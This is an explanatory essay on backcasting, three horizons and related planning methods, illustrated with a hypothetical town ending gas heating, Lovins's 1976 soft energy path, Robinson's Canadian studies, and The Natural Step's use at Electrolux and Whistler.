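# Backcasting and three-horizons methods for planning towards desired AI futures

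## What the methods do and what they can show

Backcasting is a planning method that starts by describing a future people want and then reasons backward to the steps and decisions that could lead to it. Amory Lovins and John Robinson developed it for energy policy in the 1970s and early 1980s, and others have since applied it to transport, food, housing, water and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Robinson cared less about which futures are likely than about "how desirable futures can be obtained" (quoted by The Cynefin Co, 2012, a consultancy sceptical of the method).

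Suppose a town wants no home to burn gas for heat in 2045. This goal is the end state, the future the backcast starts from. Here it is a numerical target (zero homes), but an end state can also be a picture of daily life or a set of principles. The target year, when the end state should exist, is 2045. A pathway is an ordered set of steps, with actors and conditions, that links the present to the end state. The steps here might be a ban on new gas boilers, then stronger electricity cables, then several thousand heat pumps. The ban is a decision point, a moment when an identifiable actor must make a choice that determines which pathways stay open. The planner is whoever people expect to choose the end state and carry out or revise the pathway. In this town that seems to be the council, although it may have no power to ban anything. The exercise is participatory backcasting if residents and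 landlords, and not only the council's analysts, help to write the end state and the steps.

People use the term "backcasting" loosely. Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024), in *Consolidating backcasting*, found 753 papers from 1973 to 2022 with the term in the title, abstract or keywords, and concluded that readers learn rather little from a study being called backcasting. Some of these studies are goal-oriented and focus on what life would look like once the target is met. Others are path-oriented, taking the end state as given and examining whether and how people could reach it.

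### Backcasts, forecasts and scenarios

The usual way to place backcasting among related methods comes from *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues, 2006), which sorts studies of the future by the question a user wants answered. Predictive studies are about what will happen, explorative studies about what can happen, and normative studies about how to reach a given target. The town could commission any of the six types, two in each category, which FoAM's practitioners' guide, *scenario methods*, lists by name.

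| Category | Type | What the town would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Forecast | How many gas boilers will be running in 2045 if sales follow their trend? |
| Predictive | What-if | How many if the gas price doubles in 2030? |
| Explorative | External | What could prices and national law do to us, whatever we decide? |
| Explorative | Strategic | What could follow if we bought the gas network? |
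| Normative | Preserving | How do we reach zero with today's suppliers and rules? |
| Normative | Transforming | How do we reach zero if today's suppliers and rules stand in the way? |

Backcasting belongs in the last row. Kishita and colleagues argue that ordinary planning suits a goal that can be reached within existing structures. In one of the procedures they compare, analysts set the goal, ask whether it seems attainable without structural change, and drop the backcast if it does. They also keep backcasting entirely separate from prediction, because a prediction needs some stability in the system under study, while a backcast assumes that the system will change. A backcast therefore gives no probability that the future it describes will happen, and reading it as a forecast means assuming one.

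"Normative" is also a weaker term than it sounds, since in this scheme it means only that the study aims at a goal. Nobody has to show that the goal is good, or whom it is good for, and a backcast from a bad end state can be just as well constructed as one from a good end state.

Roadmaps are closely related to backcasting. *Three horizons* (Sharpe, Hodgson and colleagues, 2016) compares such tools by how much uncertainty they can cope with and how much capacity to act they give their users. Its classic example of a roadmap is the semiconductor industry's, which assumed exponential growth in computing power. The companies that shared the roadmap also funded the research that kept progress in line with it, so they controlled much of the uncertainty themselves. Exploratory scenarios handle uncertainty better than roadmaps because they describe two to four structurally different futures, but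 they don't tell anyone what to do next. Backcasting is meant to combine some of the strengths of roadmaps and scenarios, but it also has problems found in each.

### When backcasting suits a problem

In 1996, the Swedish futures researcher Karl Dreborg set out conditions for using backcasting that people still cite. The problem should be complex, affecting many sectors and levels of society. It should need major change, because marginal adjustment will not solve it. Dominant trends should be part of the problem, so that extending them only reproduces it. Externalities, meaning costs that fall on people outside a transaction, should matter a great deal, and the market should be failing to deal with them. The time span should be long enough to leave room for deliberate choice. Sustainable Brands' *Backcasting*, a trade article, keeps the economic sense of the externality condition. Sustainability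 Methods' *Visioning & Backcasting*, a teaching wiki, changes it to influence by "external forces", which would include events such as droughts that are not externalities.

Sources differ on how far ahead a backcasting exercise should look. *Backcasting* (2026), a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, suggests at least eight to ten years, and more for infrastructure or social change. Kishita and colleagues class ten to twenty years as short-term. *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation* (Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy, 2006) gives more than thirty years as typical. An AI exercise begun in 2025 with a target year of 2035 is at the short end of these timescales.

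Dreborg's conditions are a better argument against forecasting than for backcasting. They identify problems where past trends are a poor guide. But complexity and a long time span also make it hard to know what causes what, and backcasting depends on that knowledge. Sharpe and colleagues make this criticism of many technical methods for finding pathways and decision points, which they think rely on the unstated assumption that people already understand the causes at work.

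### Three horizons and the multi-level perspective

A backcast can list what must be built but leave out what already exists. Three horizons is a framework for group discussion that considers both together. The first horizon is the established system, which in the town's case is gas boilers and the trade that depends on them. The third is the emerging system that people hope will replace it, perhaps already visible in one street with a shared heat network. The second is the contested transition between them.

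H3Uni's *Three Horizons*, a page by practitioners of the method, says that all three horizons are always present, and that some second-horizon innovations prolong the first horizon while others prepare the third. Prolonging the first is called capture and written H2-minus, and preparing the third is written H2-plus. A boiler that can also burn hydrogen, for example, might lead to something new, or it might keep the gas network going for another thirty years. The evidence for the framework is practitioners' experience. Sharpe and colleagues draw on about 180 uses of it and say they are not testing whether it works.

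The multi-level perspective comes from research on how technologies have displaced one another in the past, and it is a theory more than a workshop method. It describes three levels: niches, the regime and the landscape. Niches are protected spaces for novelty, such as a subsidised estate where every house has a heat pump. The regime is the dominant system and its rules, which for home heating include the pipes, the building code, the fitters' training and the habit of ringing the same plumber. The landscape consists of slow outside pressures, such as a warming climate or an ageing population. Displacement is more likely when landscape pressure unsettles the regime while a niche has a replacement ready. The theory does not supply an end state, but backcasters can use it to check their pathways. A pathway that runs from niche to end state without accounting for the regime's resistance is probably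 incomplete.

### What a backward step establishes

Wilson and colleagues divide backcasting into four stages: set the bounds of the problem, describe the desired future, trace trajectories between that future and the present, and identify interventions that would start them. They add that the trajectories may be worked back from the future or sketched forward with the end in mind, depending on the study. The direction makes little logical difference as long as the end state stays fixed while people ask what else would have to be true. Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg (2026), in *Walking together by asking questions*, describe this as putting desirability before feasibility. Feasibility is then considered when working out the steps between the desired future and the present.

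For example, the town wants no gas heating in 2045, and a boiler lasts about fifteen years, so the last new gas boiler must go in by 2030. The council learns something from this if it had thought of 2045 as comfortably distant. But the deadline depends on the assumptions that boilers last fifteen years and that nobody scraps one early. If the council pays households to give up boilers after five years, the deadline moves to 2040. The deadline also depends on how the town words the end state. If the town had asked for no fossil carbon from heating, gas made from farm waste could run through the old pipes, and there might be no deadline.

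Reasoning backward from an end state can show at most that the end state requires a particular step if the planner's model of the world is correct. If the step fails and the end state arrives anyway, the model was wrong.

A step can also be necessary without being sufficient. Even if boiler sales stopped on time in 2030, households could keep their old boilers running for another twenty years, or the local cables could fail under the new load. To show that a set of steps is sufficient, someone has to do the separate work of reasoning forward from the present and looking for ways the steps could fail to reach the goal.

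Several pathways may also lead to the same end state. The town could fit a heat pump in every house or lay hot-water pipes under every street. Training heat-pump fitters is necessary for the first route but much less important for the second. The council has more reason to focus on a step that every known route shares, such as ending new gas boilers, though there may be routes nobody has thought of that don't require it.

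The Cynefin Co makes a more basic objection, that the method belongs to a tradition of defining an ideal future end state in advance. This objection is serious when planners treat the end state as settled, because people learn along the way and may come to want something else. It is weaker when people can revise the end state. Wilson and colleagues describe a project in the Vancouver area in which participants made choices in a computer model, saw the region those choices would produce, and could choose again once they understood the trade-offs.

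### Six steps at 80%

Even a sound pathway can be an unlikely one. Suppose the town's route has six steps. Parliament sets an end date for new gas boilers. The next government keeps it. The electricity company strengthens the cables, colleges train enough fitters, lenders offer terms that landlords will accept, and households switch as their boilers wear out. Give each step an 80% chance, given that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole pathway is then

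0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.26,

or about 26%. Every step is a good bet, and the pathway as a whole will probably fail. For even odds overall, each step would need a chance of about 89%.

The phrase "given that all the earlier ones have happened" matters because the steps can be connected. A parliament keen enough to pass the ban is probably also keen enough to pay for training, so the later chances may be higher than they would look in isolation. Multiplying six stand-alone guesses would ignore this and could make the pathway look less likely than it is. Leaving out a step makes the pathway look more likely than it is, and a list with a missing step can still look complete. If the town also needs permission to dig up its main road, and the chance of getting it is one in two, the estimate drops from 26% to 13%.

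The 26% covers only one pathway, so it is not the chance that the town gives up gas by 2045. A second, independent pathway with the same odds would raise the chance that at least one succeeds to about 46%. If the two share their first three steps, the figure is about 39%, so alternatives that depend on the same early decisions add less than they appear to. A necessary step limits the chance of reaching the end state. If no route works without the ban and the ban has a 10% chance, the end state has at most a 10% chance, however many routes there are. Finding such a limit may be the most valuable thing a backcast can do.

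The 80% figures are made up, and backcasts seldom include any such figures. Wilson and colleagues, comparing backcasting with decision analysis (the formal scoring of options against stated objectives), write that uncertainties "underpin the approach" in backcasting and are "not addressed" by it. They also find its link to present policy weak, and propose using decision analysis for the last stage, when someone has to translate a distant future into a present choice.

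### The questions for each case

The same questions apply to all ten cases, which run from energy planning in the 1970s to AI companies' promises to pause. One question is which missing steps, conflicts between the people involved, and decision points the method exposed, with a named actor at each decision point. The 2030 boiler deadline would count, but "Society must embrace clean heat" would not, because it names no one and gives no date.

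If a backcasting or three-horizons exercise misled people, its causal model may have been wrong, its end state may have suited only the people who wrote it, or readers may have mistaken a coherent story for a probable one.

The last is who acted on the result, and the record gives some reason for caution. Kishita and colleagues list five projects from Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden, with a line on the outcome of each. One led to reports for policymakers and another to feedback from local households. A Dutch study of sustainable lifestyles had "no clear impact" in the country, a second Dutch project produced proposals and scientific followers, and the Swedish one was too recent to judge. None of the five entries lists a change to a law, budget or investment. Participants in several projects did learn things, which may matter later, but learning is much easier to report than a decision that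 someone would otherwise have made differently.

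## Energy paths in North America: how backcasting began

Planners worked back from goals before anyone called it backcasting. In the 1960s the forecaster Erich Jantsch distinguished exploratory forecasting, which follows technology forward from the present, from normative forecasting, which starts with a goal and works back to the technology needed to reach it. Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014), in *Back to the Future*, give the Apollo space programme as an example. One agency ran Apollo, and most Americans could support it without changing how they lived. Energy is harder because a country's fuel use depends on the decisions of millions of households and companies.

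Lovins (1976), in *Energy Strategy*, applied similar reasoning to the whole American energy system. Lovins, a 28-year-old physicist who represented Friends of the Earth in Britain, published the paper in *Foreign Affairs* after the 1973 oil shock. He compared two paths for the next fifty years. The "hard path", his name for existing federal policy, meant projecting past growth in demand forward and finding supply to match. The country was using about 75 quads (quadrillion British thermal units) a year, and most official projections for 2000 ranged from 130 to 170. On the hard path, the country would have 450 to 800 nuclear reactors and 500 to 800 huge coal-fired power stations by then.

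Lovins drew the "soft path" by working "backward from a strategic goal", an economy that would get virtually all its energy from renewables by 2025. The path combined efficient use with small-scale renewable sources, plus some cleaner ways of burning coal to cover the transition. It reached about 95 quads in 2000, the figure people remember, and declined gradually after that.

### From warm rooms back to coal mines

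Lovins began with what people use energy for. They want electricity only as a means to something else, such as a warm room, light, or a way to get to work. By his count, 58% of the energy Americans put to use was heat and 38% was mechanical motion, mostly in vehicles. Only about 8% had to be electricity for uses other than low-temperature heating and cooling. Yet electricity supplied 13%, and generating it took 29% of the country's fossil fuel.

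Suppose a house needs 12 units of heat over a winter. Electric heaters waste almost no energy, but a power station of the time burned about three units of fuel for each unit of electricity, so heating the house this way takes 36 units of fuel. A basement burner that is 80% efficient needs 15. Insulating the house to halve its heat demand reduces that to 7.5, about a fifth of the original amount, and the rooms stay just as warm. A forecaster who starts from electricity sales would see only a demand for 12 units of electricity, which would probably grow the next year.

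Hooker, a philosopher who had worked with John Robinson, later described the general procedure in *Towards a Philosophy and Practice of Energy Policy Making*. The planner lists the services a society wants, picks devices to supply them, and divides the amount of each service by the device's efficiency to find the fuel needed. Doing the same for power stations and refineries gives the coal, oil or sunlight needed at the start of the chain. The planner then repeats the calculation, because making the devices also takes energy and the country may lack the necessary resources. Hooker argued that every choice in this chain contains a value judgement, such as whether cheaper housing matters more than lower heating demand.

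The reversal also changed which investments looked cheap. Lovins estimated that a new coal-fired power station needed about $150,000 of capital, in 1976 dollars, to deliver the equivalent of one more barrel of oil a day, and that a nuclear station needed $200,000 to $300,000. Saving a barrel a day generally took less than $8,000.

Some of his steps depended heavily on others. He wanted vehicles to run on alcohol and similar fuels made from farm, forestry and urban waste, and he calculated that an industry 10 to 14 times the size of American brewing and winemaking could replace a third of the country's petrol. To replace all of it, he assumed that vehicles would become three times as efficient early in the 21st century. They did not, and in *A trip down the soft energy path*, his look back after forty years, Lovins reports that cars and light trucks became less efficient between 1987 and 2004.

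### Commitments that exclude each other

Lovins's most controversial claim was that the two paths were mutually exclusive. He argued that they competed for money, skills and time, even though a solar panel and a reactor can feed the same grid. President Ford's energy programme for 1976 to 1985 would cost over $1 trillion, and Lovins estimated that its new plants would absorb about three-quarters of the country's net private investment over the decade, compared with the quarter or so that energy had recently taken. A country that had spent so much on power stations would have little left for insulation, and its utilities would need customers to keep buying electricity.

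This let him identify specific decisions and who could make them. A utility could raise capital for another power station, or it could lend householders the money for solar heating and be repaid from what they saved. The federal government could phase out nuclear power, put the money into the soft path, and treat civilian reactors and nuclear weapons as one problem. He gave a rough date for the government's choice, estimating that other countries would still rely on American support to justify their own nuclear programmes for at least five or ten years.

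He was less helpful when he wrote that Americans must choose one path "as a nation", since no single person or body makes that choice. He listed more than 3,000 building codes, many of them obsolete, among the obstacles to efficiency. The planner in his backcast was sometimes Congress, sometimes a utility and sometimes several thousand local officials.

Some investments, unlike a large central power station, could keep both options open for a while. A town that built neighbourhood hot-water tanks and heated them with coal could later connect the same tanks to solar collectors or a factory's waste heat.

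### The critics and his replies

Energy companies were scornful. Lovins recalls a Senate hearing record four inches thick, with three dozen pairs of critiques and responses.

One objection was that prosperity required growing energy use, so limiting that growth would bring economic calamity. He answered by pointing to other countries. If Americans had been as efficient as the Swedes, they would have used about a third less energy, after correcting for climate and other differences. This was a good answer because Sweden was already rich and anyone could check how it used energy. But it didn't show how quickly a country with American suburbs could become as efficient.

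Critics also said that solar and wind power would need impossible amounts of storage. Lovins replied that heat is easy to store where it is used, in water tanks or beds of rock. He conceded that storing electricity on a large scale was difficult, but the economy he proposed needed little electricity. His reply is weaker if cars run on electricity, as he now expects them to in America.

Some thought a soft path would have to be coercive. Amory Lovins answered that tax incentives and public education could persuade people to insulate their roofs without penal laws, and that the hard path would itself need compulsion to find sites and capital for giant plants. Both points seem right, though his own proposed reforms included building codes, which are compulsory.

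The essay also drew a free-market objection. Bradley (2011), in *Remembering the Birth of Conservationism*, calls it a "tract for the energy-shortage times" and places it in a history that begins with President Nixon's price controls of 1971. If controls caused the shortages, the remedy was to lift them. Lovins also complained that regulation held energy prices too low, and he wanted prices to reflect the long-run cost of new supply. But he believed that oil and gas supplies were dwindling, and those who doubted scarcity turned out to have the stronger case on gas.

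### Robinson's six steps

Lovins called his method "backwards-looking analysis" in 1977. In 1982 John Robinson, working in Canada, renamed it "energy backcasting" and set out a procedure for it. His case for the method started from human choice. Wilson and colleagues, drawing on his work, write that people can deliberately bring about a future that present trends make unlikely.

Choice also makes forecasts hard to judge, because the people in a forecast can read it and respond. If a government hears that energy will run short in ten years and insulates every public building, the shortage may never come, and the forecast will have been useful but false. Acting on a forecast can also make it false by raising prices. In *The Negawatt Revolution*, on the website of CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, Lovins argues that paying for the hard path's costly new supply would have meant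 raising energy prices until people no longer wanted enough of it. Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling, as when a utility that expects demand to double builds the stations, then promotes electricity to pay for them. In each case, we learn little about whether the forecaster understood the system by comparing the forecast with the outcome.

Backcasts can be subject to the same effect. Publishing a plan to replace an industry alerts that industry, and Lovins blames lobbying by established energy companies for much of what later went wrong with his plan.

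In *Futures under glass*, Robinson (1990) extended the method to environment and development problems over 20 to 100 years. His procedure almost certainly has six steps, though Kishita and colleagues say seven before listing six. Damsø and colleagues list the same six, citing a page of the 1990 article, and also describe his 1982 version as a six-step approach. Anderson's approach, which appears in the same comparison, does have seven.

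An earlier Canadian study shows what most of the steps involve. *Determining the long-term potential for energy conservation and renewable energy in Canada* (Robinson, Brooks and colleagues, 1985) reported 28 months of work that the Canadian government funded.

1. **Determine objectives.** The analysts decide what the study is for. The Canadian team wanted to know how far conservation and renewable energy could go by 2025.
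2. **Specify goals, constraints and targets.** These give the scenario something it can fail. In Canada it had to be technically feasible and cost-effective.
3. **Describe the present system.** The base year was 1978, when renewables supplied 16% of Canada's energy.
4. **Specify exogenous variables.** These are conditions that the analysts take from outside and do not try to change. The team assumed strong economic growth and moderate population growth.
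5. **Undertake scenario analysis.** The analysts build the future system and check that supply meets demand. Robinson and colleagues found that Canada could use 12% to 34% less energy in 2025 than in 1978 and get over 77% of it from renewables, mostly biomass and hydropower.
6. **Undertake impact analysis.** The analysts ask what else the scenario would do. So much biomass and hydropower would have large effects on forests and rivers, for instance, and might conflict with goals from the second step.

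The exogenous variables matter more than their place in the list suggests. In the Canadian scenario, energy use per person falls to between two-fifths and a half of its 1978 level. Together with the totals, this implies a population about 1.7 times as large. Energy use per dollar of output falls to just over a quarter of its 1978 level, which implies an economy roughly two and a half to three and a half times as large. The team assumed this growth even though a smaller population and economy would have made its target much easier to reach.

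A later Danish example shows how the scenario step can identify a necessary measure. Damsø and colleagues wanted the Region of Zealand to supply itself entirely with renewable energy in 2050. Without intervention, demand would reach 187 petajoules, while local renewable sources could provide 129. Efficiency measures could cut demand to 75. On these figures, the region cannot reach its end state without large savings, whatever else it builds. But this result depends on ruling out energy imports. The region also had no significant formal authority over energy planning.

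Other countries took up the approach early. The Solar Energy Research Institute (SERI) in the United States compiled a collection of foreign studies and reprinted a guide to soft-path analysis with it. Robinson later moved towards participatory backcasting.

### The soft path and what happened

The outcomes in this table come from Lovins's assessment of his own work. He puts the soft path's projection 4% below actual energy use in 2000, which implies that actual use was about 99 quads.

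| | Hard path | Soft path | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US energy use in 2000 | 130–170 quads | about 95 quads | about 99 quads |
| Renewables | minor until after 2000 | virtually all energy in 2025 | 10% of energy use in 2015 |
| Coal mining | many times the 1970s level | less than double at its peak | 2.16 times the 1975 level |

The official projections were between 31% and 72% too high. Lovins's own figure was less than 1% too low after he adjusted for actual economic growth. He was far off on supply. Renewables began to grow rapidly in about 2010, which he reckons was roughly 35 years late, and the United States still ran mainly on oil, gas and coal when 2025 ended.

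He considers natural gas his main error. Like most experts in 1976, he thought it was scarce and lumped it together with oil, so he chose coal as the bridge to renewables. Had he known what geologists know now, he would have chosen gas. Congress made the same mistake with larger consequences, banning gas from power stations between 1978 and 1987 and encouraging coal instead. In his view, the article's most consequential failure was that it did not persuade the government to use its influence against the spread of nuclear weapons.

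The table suggests a mixed outcome, in which Americans ended up with roughly the soft path's demand and much of the hard path's supply. Lovins thinks events have confirmed his claim that the paths are mutually exclusive, since hard and soft technologies still compete for markets and political favour. But demand grew so slowly that the country never had to put three-quarters of its net investment into energy, so the crowding-out he feared was never tested at full scale.

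### Feasible demand, bad forecasts and the question of cause

People who praise the soft path tend to treat three separate claims as one: that the level of demand it described was feasible, that the official forecasts were wrong, and that the backcast helped bring about the outcome.

The record supports the claim that it was feasible for the American economy to run on 95 quads in 2000, give or take a few, without the calamity that critics expected. It does not show how the economy managed this, because energy use per dollar of output falls both when a factory installs better motors and when the factory closes and the country imports what it used to make. Lovins had hoped that efficiency would nearly double by about the turn of the century, but energy use per dollar did not reach the equivalent level until 2008.

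The official forecasts were wrong, but this is not much of an argument against forecasting, because better forecasters came close without working backward from a desired future. Lovins cited a June 1976 estimate by the Institute for Energy Analysis at Oak Ridge, which allowed for changing demographic and economic trends and put likely demand in 2000 at 101 to 126 quads, with the lower end more probable. The bottom of that range is about 2% above actual demand.

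The soft path was not a forecast either. CCNR's *The Hard and Soft Energy Paths* credits Lovins with forecasts that proved much closer to reality than his detractors', but he insists that he made none. He is inconsistent about this, at times treating the close match on demand as foresight while blaming hostile policy for the miss on renewables. His renewables figures did assume "aggressive support" that never came, but many of his efficiency measures were never adopted either. Car standards stalled for decades, and most states kept rewarding utilities for selling more energy. Demand still came in near 95 quads, so those measures were less necessary to reaching that level than his model implied.

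The evidence that the backcast caused the outcome is thin. President Carter invited Lovins to the Oval Office a year after the article appeared, and later said that it had helped him form his energy policy. A 1978 law under Carter let independent producers compete with utilities. Many of the harshest critics later hired the institute that Lovins founded in 1982. This is more evidence of influence than most backcasts have. However, the Oak Ridge estimate assumed a far more modest conservation programme than Lovins's. High prices were also pushing people the same way, and Gardner and Robinson (1993), in *To What End?*, observe that even interest in analysing energy demand waned when oil prices collapsed in the later 1980s. For scenario planning in general, the European Environment Agency found little compelling evidence of the benefits often claimed.

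The timing also counts against the claim that the article caused these changes. President Ford signed the car-efficiency standards into law in 1975, a year before the article appeared. After the standards took effect, American oil use per dollar of output fell by about 5% a year until oil prices crashed in the mid-1980s. When Lovins recommended that utilities finance solar heating, several gas utilities were already financing roof insulation for their customers.

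## The Natural Step: working back from principles

Lovins and Robinson both worked back from fairly detailed futures, with figures for total energy use and the share from each source. In *Backcasting from non-overlapping sustainability principles* (2000), John Holmberg and Karl-Henrik Robèrt proposed starting instead from a short list of conditions that any acceptable future must meet, and leaving the rest open. Holmberg was a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, and Robèrt was a cancer scientist who had founded the sustainability organisation The Natural Step.

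Alliance-SSD's *Framework for Strategic Sustainable Development (FSSD)*, a page by researchers who develop the method, gives four reasons for not starting from a picture of the future. Large groups find it hard to agree on a detailed description of the distant future. Technology and culture will change, so it may be unwise to fix the details early. It is hard to know whether a pictured society would really be sustainable, and hard to compare plans that start from different pictures. Robinson's Canadian study left it unclear whether its pictured society was sustainable, because the analysts considered the damage to forests and rivers only after they had built the whole energy system.

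Alliance-SSD compares the approach to chess. A good player aims for any of the many positions that meet the definition of checkmate, rather than one exact arrangement of pieces. The comparison makes success look a little easier to recognise than it is. Both players can see when checkmate has happened, but people can disagree for decades about whether a society is sustainable.

### The conditions and their tests

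Robèrt drew up four "system conditions" and refined them with other scientists, who reached a consensus in 1992, according to Johnston, Everard and colleagues (2007), in *Reclaiming the Definition of Sustainability*, an article that Robèrt co-wrote. In a sustainable society, as they put it, these things do not happen:

1. Substances from the Earth's crust, such as fossil carbon and metals, keep building up in nature.
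2. Substances that society produces, such as CFCs (refrigerator gases that damage the ozone layer), keep building up in nature.
3. People keep degrading nature physically, for example by overfishing or clear-cutting forests.
4. People live under conditions that systematically undermine their capacity to meet their needs.

Robèrt, Broman and Basile (2013), in *Analyzing the Concept of Planetary Boundaries from a Strategic Sustainability Perspective*, explain where the list came from. Its designers asked which basic mechanisms lead human activity to destroy the natural and social systems it depends on, tracing the causes as far back as they could. They then inserted a "not" into each answer. The resulting principles only exclude options, so planners can choose among all the futures that remain.

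The conditions have to pass five tests. Each must be necessary, so that any future that violates it fails, and together they must be sufficient, so that any future that meets them all succeeds. Each must also be general enough for people in any sector to use and concrete enough to guide their decisions. Finally, the conditions must not overlap, so that planners can monitor each one separately. The United Nations' Brundtland Report of 1987 defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Alliance-SSD considers this definition adequate in some ways but not concrete enough, because it gives no guidance on how to design such a society.

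The condition about human needs had trouble meeting the same tests. *Exploring the possibility of a systematic and generic approach to social sustainability* (Missimer, Robert and colleagues, 2010) examined the social side of the framework and found "dichotomies and lack of robustness". Missimer's thesis, *The Social Dimension of Strategic Sustainable Development*, then proposed five principles as a hypothesis. The Natural Step's *Sustainability principles* lists them as health, influence, competence, impartiality and meaning-making. Under them, a society must not systematically endanger people's health, shut them out of the systems they belong to, keep them from learning, treat them unequally, or stop them from creating meaning alone or together.

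The new version is more concrete, but its parts overlap more. A country that keeps girls out of school violates the principles of competence and impartiality, and probably influence too.

### How much is too much

The Natural Step's *The Four System Conditions of a Sustainable Society* explains that the conditions rule out build-up that continues indefinitely, but not mining, synthetic chemicals or disturbing a landscape in themselves.

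Suppose a factory releases 10 kg of a chemical into a lake every year. If half of what is in the lake breaks down each year, the amount levels off at 20 kg, because 10 kg then breaks down each year, as much as the factory adds. If only 1% breaks down each year, the amount levels off at 1,000 kg, but after a century it has reached only about 630 kg and is still rising. The factory could keep releasing a chemical that breaks down quickly, but it would have to stop nearly all releases of one that breaks down slowly. Robèrt and colleagues conclude the same about persistent pollutants in general. For fossil carbon, they say, society must either stop using fossil fuels or put as much carbon back in the ground as it releases.

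But a steady 20 kg might be enough to kill the fish. Read literally, the condition on man-made substances rules out only rising concentrations, so it allows a harmful one that has stopped rising.

Robèrt and colleagues concede that their principles give no way to tell exactly when someone is violating them. They compare this to obesity, where it may be hard to measure when a person takes in more energy than they use, but this is no reason to ignore the principle. The comparison is fair but limited, because a dieter can at least measure the result by weighing themselves. Robèrt and colleagues suggest combining their principles with planetary boundaries to show which violations are most urgent. These boundaries are nine proposed limits for the Earth system, such as 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The environmental scientist Johan Rockström and colleagues published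 them in 2009, with numbers for seven of the nine. Robèrt and colleagues would not want planners to rely on boundaries alone, because countries and companies might then spend their time bargaining over shares of the pollution still allowed.

### The ABCD procedure

The Natural Step turned the conditions into a four-step planning procedure called ABCD. The town from the opening example, which wanted no home to burn gas in 2045, could use it as follows.

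In step A, participants agree on what they are planning and on a vision of success that satisfies the conditions. The town might replace its ban on gas with a commitment to stop adding fossil carbon to the air. In step B, they list how the town falls short today and the assets it could use, such as waste heat from a factory. In step C, they brainstorm solutions and check them only against the vision. They ignore present budgets and infrastructure for now, so a heat network that the town cannot afford this year stays on the list.

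Step D is where participants choose what to do. Johnston and colleagues say that each investment, especially a large one that will tie up money for years, should get a yes to three questions:

- Does it bring us closer to meeting the conditions?
- Can it serve as a flexible platform for later measures that will take us the rest of the way?
- Will it bring a return, in financial, social and political terms, soon enough to keep the process going?

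The questions need to be asked together. A town that asked only about direction could run out of money before it finished an excellent heating system. If it asked only about returns, it might fit slightly better gas boilers in every house and later have to scrap them.

Step D differs from the backward reasoning in Robinson's energy studies because participants start from the present and compare possible next moves by whether they lead towards meeting the conditions. They don't have to work out what must be true in 2040 for the town to succeed in 2045, so the procedure doesn't produce a deadline like the one for the last new gas boiler.

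### Electrolux and its refrigerators

Robèrt and colleagues describe how the appliance maker Electrolux used the framework when it had to replace CFCs. The usual substitutes at the time were HCFCs, related gases that did less damage to the ozone layer. Electrolux also considered hydrocarbons, which break down in nature but can explode, and R134a, a chlorine-free gas that does not damage the ozone layer. The table sets out the company's reasoning as Robèrt and colleagues report it.

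| Coolant | Closer to the conditions? | Platform for later steps? | Adequate return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCFCs | Better than CFCs, but they persist in nature | No, a later switch to hydrocarbons would cost a great deal | Doubtful, since containing them is expensive |
| Hydrocarbons at once | Yes | Already the intended solution | No, the technology was not ready to handle them safely |
| R134a, then hydrocarbons | Partly: it spares the ozone layer, but breaks down slowly and is a greenhouse gas | Yes, the later switch would cost much less | Yes, it suited customers and the laws likely to come |

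Electrolux chose R134a and set up its production lines so that it could switch to hydrocarbons later. By 2013, it had been selling hydrocarbon refrigerators for several years. Leif Johansson, a former chief executive, said in a 2006 speech that the company took ten years to realise how much money the framework had saved and earned it.

This is a better record of action than most backcasts have, because it identifies a company, a choice and a product. However, the account comes from the people who developed the method, and it includes no cost figures and no comparison with manufacturers that didn't use it. Customers and expected legislation were already pushing Electrolux away from CFCs. The framework probably made a narrower contribution by helping the company avoid HCFCs, which looked like progress but would have led to a second expensive conversion.

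R134a also violates the condition on man-made substances if enough people use it. Electrolux accepted this because it intended to replace the coolant later, but a company can choose a good platform and still never take the next step. If hydrocarbons had remained too dangerous, or managers had lost interest, R134a could have stayed in production for decades, and in three-horizons terms it would then have been a case of capture.

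### Agreement, and what it may hide

The Canadian ski resort of Whistler was the first community in North America to adopt the framework, according to The Natural Step's *Resort Municipality of Whistler*. Robèrt and colleagues report that the resort's business association, environmental groups and political parties began with sharply conflicting opinions but agreed on a vision based on the principles.

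The vision also affected Whistler's decision on a $50 million natural gas pipeline, which a utility company had sized for fifty years of projected demand and for the 2010 Winter Olympics. Natural gas contains less carbon than propane for the same energy, so the pipeline was a step in the right direction. It did much worse as a platform for later steps because it assumed long-term reliance on fossil fuels, according to OERu, a provider of open university courses that uses the case in its teaching. Whistler turned down the proposal and got a smaller pipeline, which freed money for district heating and geothermal energy.

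People can agree on a principle because it is vague. Upham (2000), in *Scientific consensus on sustainability*, argues that The Natural Step only appears to rest on scientific consensus. He finds that it is ambiguous about how to assess risk, and that it is controversial because it implies that the physical economy, except for biodegradable material, should stop growing. To explain why companies and the public adopted it anyway, he uses the sociological idea of a "boundary object", something different groups can share while each understands it in its own way.

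Whistler fits his description in one respect. In 2005 the municipality began shipping its rubbish to a landfill in Washington State and maintained that this was in line with its sustainability plan.

Upham also argues that choosing which features of the world to sustain always involves value judgements. Johnston and colleagues disagree, claiming that the conditions extend the laws of thermodynamics to practical problems and let people assess policies objectively. Upham's argument is stronger. A town can learn from physics that burned carbon doesn't vanish, but it can't use physics to decide how many fish to keep in a lake or to establish that everyone's needs should count.

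Disagreement also returns when a group wants to go beyond the basic conditions. Pong Leung, in *Backcasting: Starting with the End in Mind*, describes how the Energy Futures Lab in Canada tried to combine the ideas of 40 people into clear statements about the energy system they wanted. One difficulty he lists is keeping the statements from feeling "watered down, generic and confusing".

A list of conditions does have an advantage when technology changes. If someone invents a better coolant, Electrolux can test it against the same list, whereas a plan for a country full of R134a refrigerators would need rewriting. But this advantage applies only to the end state, not to the pathway. Lovins chose the wrong pathway when he picked coal as the bridge to renewables, and he could have made the same mistake just as easily with The Natural Step's conditions as his goal.

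The conditions can also conflict. A dam may help a country meet the condition on fossil carbon by replacing coal, but damage a river and so go against the condition on physical degradation. The framework gives neither condition more weight. Robèrt and colleagues recommend choosing the trade-off that leaves the best starting point for meeting all the conditions later. This works if the damage is temporary and a better option is on its way, but is little help if the damage is permanent, such as the loss of a fish species.

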